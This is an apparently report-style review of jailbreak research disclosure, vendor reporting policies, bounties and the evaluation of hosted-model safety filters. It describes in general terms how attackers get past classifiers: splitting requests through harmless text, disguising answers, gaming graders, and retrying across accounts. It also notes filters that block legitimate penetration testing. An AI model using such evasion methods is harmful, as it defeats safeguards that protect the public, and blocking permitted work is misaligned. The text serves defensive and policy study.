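The largest release is a public collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts, each pairing background instructions for the model with a user's message. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gathered the prompts from 48 sources and added more than a million harmless ones, which developers can use to check for false positives. They published the collection because studies of jailbreaks use different prompts, models and scoring methods, so readers cannot compare the results.

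| Study | What anyone can get | Who can get the successful prompts or templates |
|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | Results and broad categories of attack | Authorised auditors |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | The attack program, its settings and a few redacted examples | Affected model providers |
| *ADVERSA* | Code, scores and the attacker model | Researchers who ask the author |
| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* | Code and attack features | Anyone who reads the paper |
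| Hong and colleagues | A test platform, prompts and model outputs | Anyone |

Releasing the big collection is easier to justify than its size suggests. Much of the material came from existing collections, so a single prompt in it gives an attacker little new help, and developers have had the most time to block the old prompts. Gathering them in one searchable place saves both attackers and defenders some work, but defenders have more use for half a million examples, since an attacker needs only one that succeeds.

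### Whether withholding prompts works

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues provide the best evidence on the value of withheld templates. They took the 40 templates that had drawn the most harmful answers from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and sent them, unchanged, to five hosted models. According to an AI judge, 36 of the 40 drew a complete or nearly complete harmful answer from GPT-4o mini, 28 from GPT-5 and 28 from Gemini 3 Flash. Only 7 worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Withholding the set was sensible because publishing it would have given unskilled people a ready-made attack on several popular products.

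Withholding the templates hinders skilled readers much less. The published program succeeded on all 50 test requests against three open-weight models and on 90% of them against gpt-oss-120b, and it comes with step-by-step instructions. Someone who can set it up can probably produce comparable templates for the price of the computing. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, keeping the templates secret moves the "Goldilocks zone" from people who can paste text to people who can run code. AI agents that set up and run code for their users are narrowing the gap between these groups, as are tools like Paper2Skill, which turns a published paper into a working test.

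Attackers also get prompts from each other. In 2023 Shen and colleagues studied publicly shared jailbreak prompts in a paper named after one of them, "Do Anything Now". They found that role-play and fictional framing were among the dominant strategies, which *ADVERSA* cites as a reason for naming such framings openly. This reasoning holds for broad categories, but not necessarily for a new and unusually effective template, which might not have become public if researchers hadn't published it.

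*ADVERSA* and *ContextualJailbreak* both give arguments for their choices, but neither tests whether readers could recreate what was withheld. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Volunteers with different levels of skill would get the published paper, half of them would also get the templates, and the researchers would compare how many in each group succeeded and how long they took. Developers of hosted models log requests, so a developer given the withheld templates could count similar requests before and after the paper came out. An increase would mean that attackers had rebuilt or obtained the templates, but no increase could also mean that they had changed the wording enough to avoid detection.

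### What reviewers and defenders lose

Jailbreak results need to be checked, and secrecy makes that hard. Hong and colleagues compared 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models and found that an attack's measured success depended heavily on the set-up. It varied with the model used to help write the attack and, even for the same answers, with what the AI judge was told about the harmful request. An attack could also appear to fail because the target model had not understood the disguised request, which is little evidence that the model is safe. A success rate published without the underlying prompts and outputs is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack works or how safe a model is.

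*ADVERSA* had only one conversation for each combination of model and harmful goal, so it particularly needs replication by others. Making the prompts available on request allows that in principle, but one independent researcher has to decide who is a genuine researcher and keep answering requests for years.

Defenders who are not on the list lose out too. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues gave their templates to the affected providers, but a small company that builds safety filters, or a developer whose model they didn't test, would have to run the program itself. Lent and colleagues argue that this kind of delay favours attackers, who will always make time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are busy with other work. They therefore recommend releasing demonstration code where appropriate. Authors who think their code is too dangerous to release should consider whether to publish the finding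 at all.

That last test is too strict for jailbreaks, because a warning is useful to customers and other developers even without the code. The bigger problem is that no independent party has checked the claim. Maple and colleagues propose confidential appendices, secure evidence stores and third-party checks. They also suggest timestamped submissions, so that researchers who keep an attack secret can still prove they found it first.

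Conferences could let reviewers check withheld jailbreak prompts without writing new rules. NeurIPS already lets authors submit code and data separately from the paper, and reviewers have to keep these files confidential. Authors could include the prompts there, and reviewers could run a sample before accepting the paper's main result. Because the files could leak, this would suit an ordinary jailbreak better than one that produces accurate instructions for a weapon.

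## How flaws in AI models are reported: audits of company policies and channels

Researchers who plan to tell a company about a flaw before publishing need somewhere to send the report. Software companies usually publish a *vulnerability disclosure policy*, which sets out what flaws outsiders may look for and how to report them. Many also run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. AI companies have copied both, but they often don't say whether these policies and bounties cover the ways an AI model can go wrong.

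### What the policies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for disclosure policies at 264 AI vendors. Because many companies call themselves AI companies with little basis, they drew their sample from product lists in nine AI categories kept by the market research firm Gartner. The sample includes model developers such as OpenAI and Google, as well as makers of AI applications and data science platforms. They searched security contact files, bounty platforms and the companies' own websites, then labelled every passage about AI by hand. Two coders independently labelled 100 of the 422 passages, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82 out of a maximum of 1.

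The team could find no reporting channel, not even an email address, for 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% only gave a contact. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel and about half mentioned AI.

The table shows, for some of the flaws named in the policies, how many policies accepted or rejected each one. *Prompt injection* means feeding a model text that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, for example by hiding them in a web page the model reads. *Model extraction* means copying all or part of a model by sending it many requests.

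| Flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that reject it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false answers) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are easy to misread. The 27% for jailbreaks is three of the 11 policies that mention them, so only about 1% of the 264 vendors expressly invite jailbreak reports. If one more of the 11 did so, the figure would rise to 36%. Still, it makes sense that vendors accept reports of flaws that expose their customers' data or their own intellectual property, and are much less willing to take reports about what a model says.

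That leaves many people who run into harmful content with no formal way to report it. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these vendors in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such content. The database relies heavily on news stories, which cover visible failures more than quiet data leaks, so a vendor cannot use the comparison to judge which flaws matter most.

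Policies have also been slow to follow research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was shorter for chatbots, with most of the policy changes the team recorded coming after ChatGPT's release.

### Three kinds of vendor

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors say how to report at least some AI flaws. Nine of them give detailed guidance, 29 only add AI products or flaws to an existing list, and eight direct AI problems to a separate address without offering payment. Another 115 vendors are "silent", meaning their policies don't mention AI, and the remaining 103 are "restrictive".

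The last label is misleading, because 96 of those 103 vendors had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Only seven had a policy of refusing reports of AI flaws, and one of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary. Neglect is therefore much more common than refusal, and easier to fix, since a small company can publish an email address in an afternoon.

The other labels also need careful interpretation. Google and Meta are among the nine most supportive vendors, yet both exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. A silent vendor may accept more than its policy suggests. For example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor has fixed prompt injection flaws, although its policy never mentioned them. Piao and colleagues also could not see private bounty programmes or internal testing, so they measured what an outside researcher can find out in advance, not how well a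 company protects its products.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

The vendors' most common reasons for rejecting reports of AI flaws were that the flaw had no demonstrable security impact (eight vendors) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably, which is a real difficulty with models that answer the same question differently each time. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI stated in its bounty rules that problems with a model's behaviour were not separate flaws that it could fix directly.

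The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds for most jailbreaks, such as tricking a chatbot into swearing. It fails for a universal jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, because the victims are outside the conversation. Ordinary software security has no close equivalent, since its rules protect a system's owner and users from an intruder.

The argument about fixes is stronger, since repairs to models tend to be partial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that Google opposes disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because, it says, fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Even if a complete fix does need such efforts, Google could still use a report to add a filter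 or watch for similar requests. Maintainers of ordinary software also accept reports of flaws that they can only partly repair.

A company that invited reports of every jailbreak would receive many trivial ones, so it needs a way to separate the serious cases. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this for its own findings. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats universal jailbreaks, and safeguard failures related to cyberattacks or biological weapons, as security vulnerabilities that developers should hear about before the public does. It puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. This rule is better than excluding all jailbreaks, but one of its conditions for a security vulnerability is that a feasible technical fix exists, a point Google disputes.

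### Bounties that come with secrecy

By August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both paid for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply, and those accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's programme barred participants from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's NDA covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. A researcher whose jailbreak also worked on a competitor's model could not be sure they were allowed to warn that competitor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these terms are stricter than the limited embargo customary for software, which still lets the finder tell others who are affected.

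The companies have a good reason to keep weapons-related prompts and outputs secret, but it can't justify a permanent ban on saying that a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to stop it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping full prompts and harmful outputs secret while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. This would keep most of the protection. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks requires no NDA and allows coordinated publication, which suggests that a developer can accept such terms.

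Strict terms can also discourage the people a company most needs to hear from. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the non-disclosure agreement, and one with relevant interests called it "a lot to ask". These commenters chose to post, so their comments don't show how many skilled testers stayed away.

Another complaint is that companies grade the reports themselves, often using criteria the researcher never sees. A developer that has advertised its model's resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to rate a successful one as minor, and a lower rating also reduces the reward it pays. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. An attacker could learn from the criteria for weapons-related jailbreaks which outputs experts consider most useful, so the published version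 would have to be less detailed than the one the graders use.

Both men have a stake in this debate. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, has found universal jailbreaks and had trouble reporting them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI and for governments and would probably gain work and influence from the system they propose. Both know the reporting channels firsthand, but they give only one side's account of how companies behave. The contract terms they quote are their strongest evidence because those don't depend on anyone's recollection.

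### What happens to reports

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak for a model from xAI, now SpaceXAI. In its bounty rules, the company excluded problems with its models and told people to email a safety address instead. He emailed screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

This was one report to one company, and xAI may have acted on it without telling him. But he used the address xAI had specified for such reports, and the subject was extremely serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages replies, since a written record of a known danger could later help somebody prove negligence, but they have no evidence that this was xAI's reason. They also tried Google's built-in feedback button, which gave no acknowledgement and let them report a bad answer but not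 describe a method of attack.

Industry contacts help only to a degree. Developers listen to Gleave's organisation, but they then dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

Developers' responses to a more conventional flaw were also mixed. In 2025 Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, a way for an eavesdropper to guess the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data sent. They tested it on 28 models from major providers and notified the companies affected. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had added protections by the time the researchers announced the flaw that November. Under the policies in Piao and colleagues' sample, companies are most likely to welcome reports of flaws like this one, which threatened paying customers' privacy and had a known partial remedy.

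In August 2024, a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON tested what reporting could look like with a cooperative developer. Hundreds of people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants started with documentation of what the model was for and what it could do. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that participants had to submit statistically valid reports, and that an independent panel settled disputes. The statistical requirement matters because any language model occasionally produces a bad answer, so a single screenshot doesn't establish a flaw.

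Participants earned money for showing that OLMo's documentation needed to change. This is a useful response to companies that reject reports because they can't fix the model, since a developer can always correct what it tells users about it. The event is weaker evidence of how commercial developers would act, because the Allen Institute volunteered its model and had little to lose from admitting a fault, whereas a company may have to tell customers that its product is worse than advertised.

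### The legal risk of testing

Testing a model's safeguards usually means asking for things that its terms of use forbid. The developer can respond by closing the researcher's account, which may end the project, or by threatening to sue. In the United States, researchers also worry about laws against computer intrusion and against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material. The Copyright Office has granted limited exemptions from the law on bypassing locks for security research.

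Many software companies offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. People who test jailbreaks are less protected than even the higher figure suggests, because a safe harbour normally covers research within a policy's scope, and most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them.

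In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for a legal promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for it. The technical promise is probably more valuable in practice, because a company can close an account easily and without going to court. It is also harder to keep, because a researcher's requests look the same as a criminal's to an automated system that detects abuse. The developer therefore has to know in advance who the researchers are or give them a quick way to appeal.

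Longpre, Klyman and colleagues made a broader proposal the next year in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They identified three obstacles to reporting flaws: a lack of legal protection, a weak culture of reporting and too few channels. They wanted evaluators to submit standard flaw reports and developers to run disclosure programmes. Stanford CRFM's summary of the work, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), adds a checklist for good-faith testing. The checklist helps answer the objection that safe harbours would let anyone caught misusing a model claim to be a researcher, because that claim is much easier to believe from someone who kept to agreed limits and reported promptly.

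A company's promise binds only that company, so it cannot stop a prosecutor or protect work on a competitor's model. This gap is most serious for image generators that can produce child sexual abuse material, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues reviewed in 2026, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on its form about such cases, although Google sends people to a separate legal reporting page. Researchers need to know about this risk before they start, because even a well-meaning report could be an offence if an image is attached.

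### One report for several recipients

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to fill in a separate form for each. Longpre and colleagues compared forms from AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They found five recurring problems:

- Researchers often didn't know that a channel existed, or whether they could stay anonymous. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
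- Systems differed in which flaws they accepted and how they classified them.
- Forms asked for anything from seven pieces of information to 53, yet often missed ones that developers need, such as the model's version and whether the user reached it through an app or an API.
- Recipients seldom passed reports on, and there was little evidence that developers shared them with competitors.
- Few systems gave guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

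FLARE-AI is an open-source website that turns one form into a report for many recipients. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted detail, so the site requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields, depending on the case.

The paper includes an example in which a researcher has recovered part of the weights of OpenAI models through the company's API. On the reporting form, the researcher first states that the flaw has already caused harm, that somebody could use it maliciously and that it does not involve child sexual abuse material. If it did involve such material, the form would end there and direct the researcher to the proper authorities. The researcher then answers questions about attackers and their methods, names the model, rates the flaw as severe but uncommon, explains how to reproduce it and states a plan to publish within 30 days.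 Only two of the 12 existing systems included a question about publication plans, which help recipients judge how urgent a report is.

The site then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the answers. In the example, the researcher chooses OpenAI and a general database of AI flaws. Another option is CERT/CC, the coordinator for software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts review reports that arrive this way and contact other affected companies if a report warrants action. They can also give the flaw a public CVE identifier. Contacting other companies is the most useful step for a flaw that affects several models, since the person who found it may have tested only one.

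Much of this was still a plan when the site opened on July 1, 2026. The paper describes automatic delivery to recipients chosen from dozens of organisations, but *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says the demo delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download, and researchers had to send the report themselves. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part.

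The link to CERT/CC, which runs through its reporting platform VINCE, has since become less useful for anyone who wants the US government to act. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the cybersecurity agency CISA was moving to a new platform, VINCE-NT, and would require it for all reports to the agency after November 17, 2026. VINCE remains open for reports to CERT/CC itself.

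Nobody knows whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers tried early versions by filing flaws they had already found, which helped remove confusing questions but couldn't show whether anyone would use the site unprompted. FLARE-AI's form covers more kinds of information than any of the 12 others, but the team designed the criteria for that comparison itself. The survey of existing channels is more solid, and its main finding, that reports rarely reach anyone beyond the first recipient, matches Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

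### Proposals for a clearing house

Stanford CRFM's summary proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass standard reports to everyone affected, because a website can only forward reports, with no one to judge how serious a flaw is or press a company to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more ambitious clearing house that would check who is submitting, grade jailbreaks by a common standard and tell all affected developers at once under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund provided by the developers, and release figures on how quickly each company fixed its models.

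A clearing house would deal with most of the complaints about bounties, since no company could grade its own flaws or keep a finding secret indefinitely. The published repair times would also put some of the pressure on developers that deadlines put on software vendors. But the clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It would also need many expert staff. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that used simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in each of two leading models. With that many flaws to process, a clearing house could quickly face a backlog like the one AI-found bugs have caused for software maintainers.

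It would also depend on developers joining. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already has an agreement for sharing such information. The agreement is a sensible starting point because the companies have accepted it, but outsiders can't tell how much they use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on its use, which the companies could provide with little effort.

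The US government has set up a clearing house, but for a different purpose, which is to handle cyber vulnerabilities. *Executive Order 14409* (June 2026), which also called for early government access to new models, required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The administration launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It is based in the Treasury, with support from CISA and the Pentagon.

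Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in software. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* lists its tasks as coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities, confirming them, and prioritising repairs and patch distribution. None of these tasks covers a chatbot that gives out weapons instructions. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* describes Gold Eagle as working within VINCE to speed up the initial sorting of reports. CISA's guidance, quoted in the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, is to keep using the existing process for traditional disclosures.

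Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported in August that experts considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown even for software, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Carnegie Mellon University has suggested that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could become part of the federal reporting chain. That would help with jailbreaks only if the government widened Gold Eagle's remit and developers accepted reports that most of them now turn away.

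## Experiments on safety filters in hosted models

A developer that accepts jailbreak reports also needs a way to act on them, which for a hosted model is usually a safety filter. Filters are fairly easy to experiment on because testers can attack one, count how often they succeed and record how long it took.

### How a filter works

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* uses two fine-tuned language models as classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. After every token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer mid-sentence. Because the classifier runs while the model writes, users don't have to wait for a check at the end.

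The training data come from a "constitution", a set of written rules on what the classifiers should block, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and what they should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise disguised requests. The list of allowed topics keeps the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions a chemical. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples.

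Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more attacks but also more honest users. Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives.

When a filter flags a request, the system can refuse it or, as with Fable 5, redirect it to another model. Flagged cybersecurity requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Redirected users still get an answer, so a false positive is less disruptive than a refusal would be.

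### Anthropic's first tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of these, 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours over two months. They tried to make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that got answers to all ten. An AI grader accepted an answer if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

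None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five. In the best reports, testers often exploited the grader instead of the filter. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others drew out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. One report seemed to contain answers to all ten, but only because a programming error let the system keep sending text after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed that error.

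The prototype was impractical as a product because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a version with smaller classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, and tested it on thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks. Claude blocked 14% of them without the filter and more than 95% with it. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filter increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filter also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

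The two sets of results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused nearly half of all traffic, while the practical version had been tested only with automated attacks.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight questions related to chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The filter held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got past it on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* confirms that the four shared $55,000 in prizes.

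Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from the grader at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the filter unchanged all week, although it could normally fix a weakness as soon as it noticed one. Both points are fair, but a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to report a success.

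Willison objected to the target itself because he thought that a jailbreak answering only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic replied that a novice needs help with nearly every step of making a weapon. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate the best tester achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to ten in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This argument is persuasive for novices, but Willison's objection holds for experts, because a trained chemist who is missing only one step has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer.

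### Few attackers among many users

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the filter would block nearly all of the ten harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 500 harmless requests for every harmful one.

A developer that closed accounts after a single block would therefore ban almost only honest customers. Catching 99.9% of harmful requests instead of 99% would barely change this, because so few requests are harmful. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would reduce the wrong blocks to about 500, or 50 for each attacker.

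The average also doesn't show who gets blocked. Few people ask a chatbot about toxins or breaking into computer networks, and most of the false positives fall on those who do so for legitimate work, such as toxicologists and security testers. Some of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic expected Fable 5's filter to stop legitimate work such as penetration testing, in which clients pay experts to break into their systems, until the company had better ways to identify trusted users.

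### A cheaper filter that reads both sides

Further tests exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could split a request into pieces and scatter them through a longer, harmless text. They could also have the model disguise its answer, which the output classifier misclassified because it evaluated the answer without the request. The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses a single classifier to evaluate the answer together with the request.

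This alone made the filter use about 50% more compute, so Anthropic added a first check that uses less. In the final version, this check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines both scores.

The table compares four versions. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got more than five of eight weapons-related questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

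| Version | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| The same, after a small classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| The same, after a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell, by a factor of about 40 between the second row and the last. The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. If the old rate still held, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, and testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

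Most of the fall in refusals did not come from the new architecture. Anthropic compares the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests that the filter correctly refused.

Paid testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

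### What outside testers found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a fortyfold increase in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak to the earlier model, while experts spent more than seven hours on the later one and had to invent a new method. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily. AISI often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to bypass.

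More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. If so, a company with weak safeguards can improve them without waiting for a scientific advance.

FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, compared companies directly by testing seven hosted models in June and July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers combined 67 known jailbreak techniques, many of them from public forums and code repositories, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

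The attacks had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried every attack on eight requests per area and dropped those that failed on more than half. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and then on the full set. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area. The table shows the results for each company's newest model.

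| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The figure is a statistical lower bound because nobody found a jailbreak to price. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

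None of the 1,000 random attacks worked, but if the sample was representative, up to about 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations could still work. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, although the team considers these more effective against the strongest defences.

AI graders decided which attacks worked. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the graders had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows. But the graders did not check whether the answers were correct, and a jailbreak can make a model less competent. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this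 loss of competence disappears as models improve, so developers shouldn't rely on it for protection.

Progress has differed between companies. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI, working with OpenAI, found GPT-5 better protected against weapons-related requests than the earlier o3. The expert attacks on SpaceXAI's models included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier.

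These tests measure how much effort an attack takes, but not how attackers respond when a model refuses them. Some may give up. Others may switch to another company's model, such as Grok, and then the safeguards on Fable 5 protect the public only as far as Grok's do. Switching is harder for attackers who need an ability that only the strongest models have. The tests don't measure how many attackers are in each group.

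### Trying again

An attacker who fails can try again. If an attack gets through 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A filter that stops 99% of attempts is therefore weak protection against an attacker who has a few hours to keep trying.

Monitoring lowers the chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts gets 100 attempts and is back at 63%, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to get a new account. Identity checks and bans that cover a person's other accounts make this harder. The limit also has to allow for false positives, since a toxicologist might have ten work requests blocked within days.

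Current models have failure rates of this size. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models, covers 54 models and estimates the chance that one attempt gets harmful help. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. With independent attempts, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 tries on Astra and 11 on Neon. (One success here means one harmful answer, which is much less than a universal jailbreak.)

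However, attempts by real people are not independent. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages got past the models' safeguards. The average was more than 1,200 messages per person. If everyone had sent that many, with the same 2.8% chance each time, nearly everyone would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people did, about a quarter. Some of the others may have tried just a few times, but skill probably explains much of the difference. Those who succeeded averaged 133 successful messages each, which suggests that someone who finds a working method keeps using it.

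Monitoring is therefore more useful against unskilled attackers, who trigger many blocks and learn little from them, than against experts. An expert can develop an attack on another model first, so that it works almost immediately on the monitored one. The developer then has to notice the harmful answers or hear about the method from someone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

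### Makers testing their own filters

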